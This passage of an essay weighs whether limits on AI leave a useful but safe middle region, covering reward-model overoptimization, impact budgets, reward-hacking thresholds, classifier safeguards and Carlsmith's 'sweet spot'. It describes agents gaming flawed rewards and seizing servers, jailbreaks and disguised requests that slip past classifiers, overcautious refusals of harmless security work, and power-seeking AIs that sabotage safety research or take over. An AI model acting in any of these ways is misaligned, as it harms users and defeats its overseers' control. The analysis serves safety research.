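With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest true score, 1, at d = 2, which is 4 nats, or picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone, though the small reward model's score is still rising. The curve is flat near the top, so a developer who overshoots by 10%, to d = 2.2, still gets 0.99. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000, so the evidence for this shape goes beyond the data used to fit it.

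A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that a safe distance needn't shrink as the model grows. But reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a developer can infer little about a suitable distance for one training method from another. When Gao and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty, the true score at each distance was no better than without it. The penalty acted like stopping training early, which changes the model's position on the frontier without moving the frontier. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

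Later work has mostly confirmed that the true score rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods that train directly on people's choices without building a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the true score, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. A plain quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fits about as well, so the evidence for the exact form is weaker than the evidence for a rise and fall.

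Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain is proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K beyond about log M adds nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues found. They tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

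Adding data raises the allowed gain slowly, because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M from 12.6 to 14.9, which allows about 9% more gain. Doubling the gain would require raising M to the fourth power, or about 10²² comparisons. A developer who relies on this limit alone can safely make modest improvements without much more data, but very large ones are nearly out of reach.

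All these curves describe the quality of answers. A language model past its peak writes worse answers than it could, but that isn't a disaster, and the experiments gave it no chance to cause one. The curves support the graded view of how usefulness responds to this limit, but they don't show how the risk of severe harm responds.

### Raising an impact budget until something useful happens

A third limit applies to consequences. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalizing an AI for how much the world differs from what it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. The developer starts with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then relaxes it until the AI first does something useful. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a similar procedure, but with a penalty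 based on how much an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Gaining control of a data centre scores high on this measure because it would help the agent achieve almost any goal.

A made-up example shows when the procedure works. Suppose an agent has two plans. Repairing a database earns a reward of 10 and has an impact of 1. Seizing the company's servers earns 100 and has an impact of 50. With a hard cap on impact, the agent does nothing if the cap is below 1, makes the repair if it is at least 1 but below 50, and seizes the servers once it reaches 50. The developer has a wide range of caps that lead to the repair, but the switch to seizing the servers is abrupt.

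With a penalty, the agent maximizes reward − λ × impact. As λ falls, the repair becomes worth doing at 10, and the agent switches to seizing the servers at about 1.8. If seizing the servers earned 1,000 instead, it would become worth doing at λ = 20, before the repair, so the agent's first action would be the harmful one. The larger reward would change nothing under a hard cap. Under a penalty, the agent first adopts the plan with the most reward per unit of impact, and a developer who has misjudged the reward may not know which plan that is.

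Both versions require a measure that rates harmful plans as high-impact. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, responded to Turner's proposal by doubting that any measure can be value-free, safe and non-trivial at once. A value-free measure uses no information about what people care about, a safe one rules out every catastrophe, and a non-trivial one still lets the agent do something worthwhile.

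Curing a common disease changes hundreds of millions of lives. An impact measure that ignores values will score the cure about as high as an equally large change for the worse, so a limit strict enough to forbid the harm also forbids the cure. If the designers design the measure to account for which changes people would welcome, they have to specify human values, which a limit on impact was supposed to avoid.

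Turner's measure is meant to avoid this problem by counting the agent's power rather than every change it makes. That may catch many of the plans Yudkowsky worries about, since taking over the world requires power. It less clearly catches harm that brings the agent no power, such as releasing a poison. Shah's doubt is not a proof, though, and it is weaker for small tasks. A database repair changes so little that even a crude measure may distinguish it from a catastrophe.

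### Thresholds in reward hacking

The agent with two plans switched from one to the other at a single setting, although neither plan had changed. An optimizer chooses whichever plan scores highest, so its behaviour can change suddenly when one plan's score overtakes another's. The same can happen when the agent becomes more capable.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such switches in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents of different sizes on each, and scored the agents on the true reward, meaning the one they wanted. In five cases more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five it fell sharply at a threshold.

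In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small networks let the car merge and slow the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stop the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never have to brake. This raises average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never reach the highway.

To see why this happens suddenly, suppose merging gives an average speed of 50, while blocking the ramp gives 45 for a clumsy agent and 51 for a skilled one. As the agent improves, the score for blocking rises smoothly, but the agent's behavior doesn't change until that score passes 50, when the car stops. A developer who watched only journey times would have seen no trend to extrapolate.

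Checking the flawed reward against the true one on ordinary behaviour wouldn't have helped much either. Pan and colleagues found that the two had a strong positive correlation in most of their cases. They suggested instead comparing each new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted agent of moderate ability, to detect when the new one starts acting strangely.

The researchers deliberately built flaws into these rewards, so four out of nine isn't an estimate of how often thresholds occur in practice. Some flaws did no damage. In Riverraid, they rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and counted the game score as the true reward. More capable agents mostly survived longer and also scored more points. The designers also determined what counted as a failure. In the COVID simulation, larger agents kept both infections and restrictions low by imposing restrictions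 early, but they lost true reward because it included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason.

The danger of a threshold also depends on whether the developer can recover after crossing it. Pan and colleagues were working in a simulator, so they could go back to the smaller network. If an agent switches to seizing servers, the developer can do the same only if she can take the servers back. Sudden failure therefore matters more to Yudkowsky, who expects the first serious mistake to be the last, than to someone who expects to make many mistakes and correct them.

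### When reward errors have heavy tails

Gao and colleagues' curve is smooth, which makes the KL penalty seem safer than an impact budget. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this smoothness depends on the kind of mistakes a reward model makes.

KL divergence is an average, so a model can make a rare behaviour much more likely while staying close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a certain strange answer once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The answer becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make no action more than about 9% more likely. If the reward model mistakenly gives the strange answer a score of 1,000, the average score rises by about 10 without any benefit to users.

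Whether there are always more such answers to exploit depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A heavy tail, like that of incomes or financial returns, thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. A bell curve has a light tail. The table gives the distance a model must move to raise its average score by at least about 10 using errors above a given size. The probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

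| Error size exploited | How often the model must do it | Distance with a heavy tail (nats) | Distance with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1% of answers | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| above 100,000 | 0.01% of answers | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the distance needed to exploit the errors falls towards zero as they get rarer and larger, while with the light tail it stays at about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors have a heavy tail and the true value doesn't, then for any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy stays within the limit, earns an arbitrarily high measured reward, and is hardly better for its users than the reference model. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. "Catastrophic" here means only that the true benefit disappears.

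With light tails, a small permitted departure can raise the measured reward only a little. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, and Gao and colleagues' decline does not occur.

Whether the errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a bell curve with a spread of 1, and only mediocre answers, those within 1 of the average, have any error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but an answer with an extremely high score is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large positive error. Selecting hard for high scores therefore brings the true value back to average.

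Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for the highest-scoring nonsense. A model that produced their best result 1% of the time would have to move more than 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. This is reassuring, but they searched very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. These results also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely happens because real errors aren't independent of true value.

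By the theorem, bad policies exist within a small distance, though training may not find them. A developer can also rule them out by capping the reward, which works for an Atari game. But real gains and losses in stock trading are themselves heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would leave a trading agent indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### A proof that the middle is not empty

Thresholds and heavy tails are ways a limit can fail. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) claim more broadly that removing the limit entirely nearly always ends badly, and that some intermediate setting is better than having no AI.

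The paper models an agent that knows exactly how the world works and chooses the policy whose outcomes score highest on a flawed reward. It compares this agent with one that knows nothing. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random goal rearranges the world. An outcome counts as a catastrophe if it is worse than a threshold between these two results, so in this model the danger comes from competence.

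To make an unlimited agent safe, the designers must put a certain amount of information about their real preferences into its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that the number of bits is at least

(1/a) × D.

For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the largest of these chances. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so when a is small, they must describe many acceptable ones. D grows as good outcomes become rarer.

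For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes. Milder assumptions give a much smaller figure. If the catastrophe threshold is 0.5, an agent with a random goal typically scores no more than 0.001, and a is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The huge figure comes from assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome. Specifying one exact future might take that much, but picking out some acceptable future takes only ten bits if one in a thousand is acceptable. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't generalize from one outcome to another. A second version lets it generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, which is still much less than people or language models manage.

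Their other main result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it near the best it could do with no information. However few bits the designers provide, some combination of reward and penalty strength makes the agent do better, on average, than an uninformed one. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

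So the middle region exists in this model when the usefulness bar is just above the baseline of having no AI. The law doesn't determine how far above that baseline the agent can get. It also concerns the average result, which could in principle hide a small chance of something terrible. Yudkowsky could accept the whole law, because his usefulness bar is much higher.

### Counting safe policies

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the strongest impossibility claim, that safe policies become vanishingly rare as AI grows more capable. In one of its charts, the share of perfectly safe policies is 1 in 16 for a system with 2 bits of capability and 1 in 65,536 for a system with 4 bits.

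A system that reads two bits and answers 0 or 1 can receive 4 different inputs. It can give either answer to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. Four bits form 16 inputs and allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies, and n bits allow 2 to the power 2ⁿ. If exactly one policy is safe, its share is 1 in 16 for two bits, 1 in 65,536 for four, and about 1 in 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

Yao's result depends almost entirely on the assumption that only one policy is safe, which means that every input has exactly one safe answer. If only 2 of the 16 inputs were dangerous and either answer were fine for the other 14, a quarter of all policies would be safe. In general the share is 1 in 2ᵏ, where k is the number of dangerous inputs, so it shrinks as the number of ways to do harm grows, which may or may not happen as fast as capability grows. Yao also requires a safe policy to get every input right. If a policy may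 give one wrong answer out of 16, then 17 policies qualify even when each input has only one safe answer, and the share rises to about 1 in 3,900. Yao's example of the one safe policy is a system that answers 0 to everything, which is another version of Yudkowsky's rock.

A policy can also be easy to find even if it is a tiny share of all possible policies. The policy that correctly reports whether a 4-bit number is odd is also 1 in 65,536, and any beginner can write it. The share would matter if developers picked policies at random, but they train models on examples. Each example with a known answer rules out half of the remaining policies, so 16 examples leave only one. Real systems have far too many possible inputs to show them all, so training must rely on the model to generalize. Models often generalize well because training favours simple patterns over arbitrary ones. They don't always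 generalize as intended, which is a serious problem, but nobody can work out how often this happens by counting policies.

The paper also offers a geometric proof that robustly safe neural networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume among the possible settings of a network's parameters. The proof starts from a safe network and shifts its parameters until its safety margin drops below the required level. This works only if the network starts exactly at that level, because a network with margin to spare stays safe under every small enough shift and so sits inside a region of safe networks that does have volume. A further theorem, that training will almost never reach the safe set, assumes as an axiom that the set is thin. Yao's own simulation suggests that safe policies are uncommon but well above measure zero, since 186 of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random (0.372%)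 had a hazard probability below 1%.

Yao shows that checking whether a policy is safe on all inputs belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This remains true if the policy may fail on a tiny fraction of inputs, but with n input bits that fraction must be below 1 in 2ⁿ, which is less than a single input. Yao thinks society will demand fewer than one failure in a billion. The theorem applies to that standard only for systems with fewer than 30 input bits, and a computer can try all of their inputs, which number at most about half a billion. For larger systems, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the standard is met.

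Random tests offer little protection against somebody who searches for the rare inputs that fail, and Yao argues that a capable, misaligned AI would search for them. A developer would want a guarantee for such an AI that covers every input. The theorem leaves this possible because it rules out only a fast method for checking every possible policy (unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false), and she needs to check only her own. She could choose a design that is easier to check, though it would probably be simpler and weaker.

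## Removing dangerous abilities while keeping useful ones

A short horizon, a KL penalty and an impact budget each restrict everything an agent does. But Mateusz's laboratory assistant doesn't need to be persuasive to do its job. A developer who could remove its ability to persuade and keep the rest might get a useful system at little risk, even if every general limit would make the system too weak to be useful before making it safe.

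### Two abilities instead of one

Suppose an AI has a biology skill, b, and a hacking skill, h, each between 0 and 1. Its owner only wants biology, so usefulness equals b. Suppose also that a disaster requires both skills, so risk equals b × h. The usefulness bar is 0.6 and the risk ceiling is 0.1, as in the one-limit model. If the developer can set the two skills separately, she can leave biology at 1 and hold hacking at 0.1.

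She may not be able to, because training that improves one skill often improves the other. If k units of hacking skill come with each unit of biology skill, then h = k × b, and the risk is k × b².

| k | Risk at the bar (b = 0.6) | Acceptable levels of biology skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.60 to 1 |

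When k = 1, the two abilities are the same, and the risk follows the earlier x² curve, which left no middle region. A middle region appears once k falls below about 0.28, and at 0.1 the developer doesn't need to limit biology at all. Two people thinking of different abilities can therefore disagree about whether a middle region exists and both be right.

A selective limit is meant to lower k. It can also reduce b or block harmless work, and those losses are its alignment tax.

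### The bounded-AI proposal

Mateusz pessimistically assumes that neither a pause in AI development nor a full solution to alignment will arrive in time. He proposes building only systems that may have large effects in one chosen field, obey limits inside that field, and have little effect outside it. For each system, the developer has to determine how far its effects can go, and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the field. The system qualifies if the answers are enough to show that running it won't cause unacceptable damage.

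The limits outside the field have to be stricter, because developers have less control there. A developer who is unsure of the limits has to rely more on being able to interrupt the system, which works only if harm becomes noticeable before it becomes unacceptable. She also has to understand the field well, so Mateusz rules out automating alignment research as a whole, which was Ngo's favourite use for an intermediate system, and allows only the parts that people can reliably check.

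The evidence that abilities can be separated is mixed. Early in 2025, Mateusz could cite o1, an OpenAI model that answered PhD-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly. That was an accidental weakness in one model, however, and doesn't show that a developer can create a chosen weakness and keep it. Among humans, those who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, but someone with dyscalculia can struggle only with numbers.

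The post discusses a scheme that would use language to separate research from persuasion. Developers would train a scientist AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian, and a weaker AI would translate its output into English only when the output concerned medical research. The scientist AI couldn't talk anybody into releasing it without first tricking the translator. Mateusz doesn't treat this as necessarily a serious plan, but it illustrates how a developer could weaken one ability by withholding something that ability depends on.

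A commenter objected that convincing the leading companies isn't enough, because many others will soon be able to build powerful unaligned AI and one of them will. The commenter would rather use a bounded AI for a pivotal act, but thought that, with current understanding, it would be hard to build one that reasons excellently in a narrow field but can't reason about taking over the world. In the terms of the example, k is too high. Mateusz replied that how people weigh the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in wide use, so good bounded systems might change their minds. Those systems could change the mind of a cautious company, but not a reckless one.

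### Prediction without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) draws the line between understanding the world and pursuing goals in it. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. Both parts account for their own uncertainty.

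They expect such a system to speed up science, to help researchers build smarter AI more safely, and to act as a guardrail on other AIs. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause various harms. If people had set the limit at 1 in 10,000 and the estimate was 1 in 1,000, the guardrail would stop the action.

Even a pure predictor might learn to influence events. A published election forecast can change how people vote, so a system trained for accuracy could be rewarded for self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would use a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers. They would also ask the system about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or affects nothing, so its forecast can't change the result there.

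They argue that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to that solution. By contrast, more computing makes an agent with a flawed reward better at exploiting the flaw. The argument is reasonable, though they had not yet built the system. But a predictor can be very accurate on average and still be wrong about rare cases, and a guardrail has to judge actions that a capable agent may have picked because the guardrail underrates their danger.

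A harder objection is that somebody can turn a strong predictor into an agent. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2012 essay Mateusz quotes, described a "tool" AI as a program that calculates which action would best achieve some result and then displays the answer. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky was arguing that a small change makes an AI much safer, but turning a tool into an agent is an equally small change. The owner of a Scientist AI could write a program that lists possible actions, has the AI estimate how likely each is to bring about what the owner wants, carries out the best one and repeats. The system as a whole would then have goals, even though the predictor would still have none.

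The program needs good candidate actions, and listing them at random would be hopeless for a difficult task. But an owner could ask the predictor what an expert would probably do next. Owners would have a reason to do this, since agents are much more useful than tools in many fields. If the design works, it protects a careful owner from an AI with unwanted goals of its own, but it does little to stop an owner who sets out to build an agent.

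### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo the safeguards that developers usually add after the main training.

The team removed text about dangerous biology before training began. A program first searched every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and were kept. A small classifier could then check the rest and remove only those that were actually about dangerous biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents in the main phase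 of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Models can score well on such tests without having the knowledge. On the public version, choosing the longest of four answers is right 46% of the time, so the team dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question. In a harder format, where a model can't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent overall loss on general tests outside biology, but any loss is most likely in the harmless biology closest to what the filter removed.

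The filtered models also still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the material they had missed. That is over ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much for someone who already has the equipment, but they think good data would be harder to get. The biology tests and related sets cost over $200,000 to make, according to their creators.

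A filtered model can still use dangerous facts in the text it reads, such as search results. This could be an advantage when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because it could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. The method is also unproven on stronger models. The team's models were weaker than others of their size, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

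Filtering doesn't seem to work on every kind of bad behaviour. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, but a model can become rude or compliant without learning any such fact.

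### Blocking particular topics

A classifier stops particular conversations but leaves the ability in the model. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on artificial examples generated from a list of plain-language rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype was hard to break but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version used 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations in *Constitutional Classifiers*, so it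 represents only about 19 extra refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the system's compute in stages. They first replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute. Then they put a lighter classifier in front of it, which uses a third as much compute and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. The average compute is therefore 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of what it would take to run the combined classifier on everything. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple formula for detecting signs of harmful content in numbers the main model has already computed.

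| System | Computing cost (single classifier = 1) | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 0.67 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for both sides | 1 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first | 0.19 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first | 0.025 | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model and flags 0.05% of ordinary conversations. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of the systems compared. But they would have expected to find only about 1.8 at the single classifier's rate, so this is little evidence of better protection. There is much stronger evidence that the system became far cheaper without becoming weaker.

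Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise that attackers had used, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get worse help than an honest user. However, the size of the drop varied a lot, and the team expects that people can find attacks that reduce accuracy less.

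These numbers are about as favourable as any in the field to the view that safety and capability trade off by degrees. But they come from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about in ordinary work. Computer security is a harder test, because millions of programmers deal with it every day.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (2026) states that they have the same parameters. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos, which it offers only to people and organizations it has vetted.

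In one test, with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. On most interfaces, when a user asks Fable for this kind of help, a classifier flags the request and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable is about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. The public therefore loses nearly all of the new model's advantage there but keeps it in most other fields.

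Wrongful refusals have been the larger drawback. When Anthropic launched the previous version, Fable 5, in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complaining that the model refused even to read a blog post if it had anything to do with security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a later classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In biology, the problem shrank quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

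Fable 5.1 blocks harmless security work less often than Fable 5 did at launch, but more often than Opus 5 does. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. The company therefore accepted more wrongful refusals than it does for a weaker model, although better classifiers reduced the total.

The system card also reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly refused none of a set of harmless but sensitive requests through Anthropic's programming interface, and only 0.34% on its website. Anthropic switched off the classifiers for the test, so these figures don't include their effect. They do include the effect of a milder limit, the written instructions that the website adds to every conversation. With those instructions, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.67% to 99.53%.

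The adviser Mattsson and colleagues describe couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Vetting users gives the developer some of that information, so she can offer the same ability to a hospital laboratory and withhold it from a stranger. Vetting and topic classifiers guard against dangerous users, but not against an AI with bad aims of its own, which is Yudkowsky's main worry. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they shared an underlying model.

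### Abilities that serve both purposes

Selective limits work best on knowledge that few people need and few documents contain. Bengio and colleagues name persuasion, deception and programming among the abilities that could make a superhuman agent dangerous, but customers pay for at least two of these.

Mateusz would give a programming agent the ability to engineer software but not the ability to insert flaws on purpose. Training one without the other seems hard, since an engineer who can recognize and repair a flaw usually knows how to create it. Anthropic doesn't try to separate the two skills, and instead lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code, the readable version of a program, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a sensible guess about who is asking, but the rule blocks honest researchers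 who have only the compiled program, and it doesn't stop attackers from studying open-source software.

Advanced biology has the same problem. In a small exercise in the system card, teams of biologists used the new model to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model. Anthropic ran the exercise to judge how dangerous the model was, and counted success as evidence of risk because a model that can replace a rare specialist on a defensive project may be able to do the same on a weapons project.

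Persuasion is even harder to recognize by topic, because covert influence campaigns involve ordinary work such as editing text, sorting posts and fixing code. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model helped write messages for a social media campaign but refused to plan the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look like independent people. It based this distinction on the purpose of the work, which it could identify only because the conversation revealed it. Anthropic also tested whether a version without safeguards could run such a campaign by itself. That version scored in the range the company associates with its higher risk tier, but its targets were simulated, and the company called the result inconclusive.

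A model can learn to plan from documents on unrelated topics, such as a cookbook, a military history or a building schedule, so a developer can't filter out planning by removing a small set of documents. If Yudkowsky is right that hard research and outwitting people draw on the same skill, k is close to 1 for the ability that matters most to his argument. A developer who wants a strong planner then can't remove only the dangerous part of its planning, so she has to limit how far ahead it plans, what it may do or who may use it.

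## Capable enough to help with safety, too weak to take over

A strong planner that keeps its dangerous abilities could still be worth running if it improves safety research and can't yet take over. Much of the current debate about the middle region concerns whether such an AI will ever exist and, if so, for how long. In this debate, "useful" means useful for making AI safer, and the risk is that AIs take control of the world from people.

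### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith starts with a simple model of one AI developer. Her capability frontier is the most powerful AI she has developed or deployed so far. Her safety range extends up to the most powerful AI she could develop or deploy safely. She avoids disaster as long as her frontier stays inside that range. She can extend the range through safety research, evaluate risks to find its limit, and hold back when her frontier gets close to it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a toxic slime. The explorers have a heat-lamp to melt the slime and a weak flashlight to find it, and they need the patience to wait until it melts.

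Capable AIs help developers build still more capable ones, and they can also help with safety work, which extends the range of capability that developers can handle safely. If AI labour speeds up only capability research, Carlsmith expects developers to end up quickly with AIs they can't control, unless they hold back a great deal.

In the 2025 essay that also contains his reply about pivotal acts, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" for using AI to make AI safer. It has two conditions:

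1. The most advanced AIs are capable enough to improve safety work radically, if people manage to draw those abilities out of them.
2. Taking over from humanity is not an option for these AIs, given the countermeasures that people have put in place.

He calls a takeover "not an option" when the AIs have no way of taking over with more than a trivial chance of success. This depends on what the AIs can do, not what they want, so an AI with bad aims can be in the sweet spot. It also depends on the world around the AI. Secure software, monitoring for rogue AIs and defences against engineered diseases widen the sweet spot by raising the level of capability at which a takeover becomes possible, and AIs can help build these protections.

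Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs become useful enough at 60 points of capability and could take over at 70, and that the frontier rises by 2 points a month. The sweet spot between the two lasts five months. If better countermeasures raise the takeover threshold by 1 point a month, it lasts ten. If AI labour improves countermeasures fast enough to raise the threshold by 2 points a month, the frontier never reaches it while those rates hold. But if the AIs mostly speed up capability research, so that the frontier rises by 5 points a month and the threshold by only 1, the sweet spot lasts two and a half months.

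How capable an AI must be to help with safety may depend on the kind of work. Carlsmith suggests that AIs might be able to help with negotiations between rivals before they can do alignment research.

He also thinks the sweet spot is a natural place to slow down. Developers who stop before they reach it gain time mainly for human researchers, while those who stop inside it gain time for capable AIs to work on safety. If they stop later, they are working with AIs that could already take over. He doesn't consider this argument decisive, because developers who race ahead and promise to stop at the last moment give others good reason to doubt them. Restraint may also get easier with practice, so an early pause might not make anyone less willing to pause again.

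Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could take over and people rely on them to choose not to. He doubts that countermeasures alone can contain superintelligent agents, so anyone who builds such agents will probably have to enter this zone. The danger within it grows by degrees, as the AIs gain more and easier ways to take over and as a takeover requires fewer of them to cooperate.

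### Doubts about reaching it and staying there

Carlsmith says it isn't clear that people will get to benefit from a sweet spot. AIs might become able to take over as soon as they become really useful for safety, or even earlier. If the upper edge in the example were at 55 points, there would be no sweet spot. Even if one exists, it might be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it, or they might not notice they are in it.

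Developers could also spend a long time in the sweet spot and get little from it, because safety research is hard to judge. If they can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't train an AI to produce the good kind. A power-seeking AI, even one too weak to take over, also has a reason to do poor work on safety while doing excellent work on everything else, which Carlsmith calls differential sabotage. Work that is harder to evaluate is also easier to sabotage.

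One reader of the essay imagined asking AIs for a theory of how an AI's mind works. The reader was unsure whether people would spot a subtly wrong theory, but thought it would be hard to write a compact theory that makes many correct predictions and still hides a dangerous error. This is somewhat reassuring for fields where people can check a theory's predictions.

Carlsmith also worries that the abilities needed for capability research may arrive well before those needed for safety research, and that companies may not put enough money or computing power into safety when the time comes.

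Another reader, whom Carlsmith addresses as John, questioned whether the safety range is a single quantity. It could mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right according to the best current understanding, the most capable AI it could handle given how well its staff really coordinate, or the most capable AI it will in fact aim for and survive. John thought these could be very far apart, since in his view no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. He also pointed out that every developer has its own frontier and its own range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

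Carlsmith replied that he had named many of these complications in the earlier essay and left them out of the model to keep it simple. That essay notes that the model works for any fixed standard of safety, and that when there are many kinds of capability, the aim is to avoid the unsafe regions. This answers the worry about many dimensions fairly well, but it is less helpful on the gap between what a company could do and what it does, since the same company's safety range can be wide by one of these measures and narrow by the other.

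### Four claims against the sweet spot

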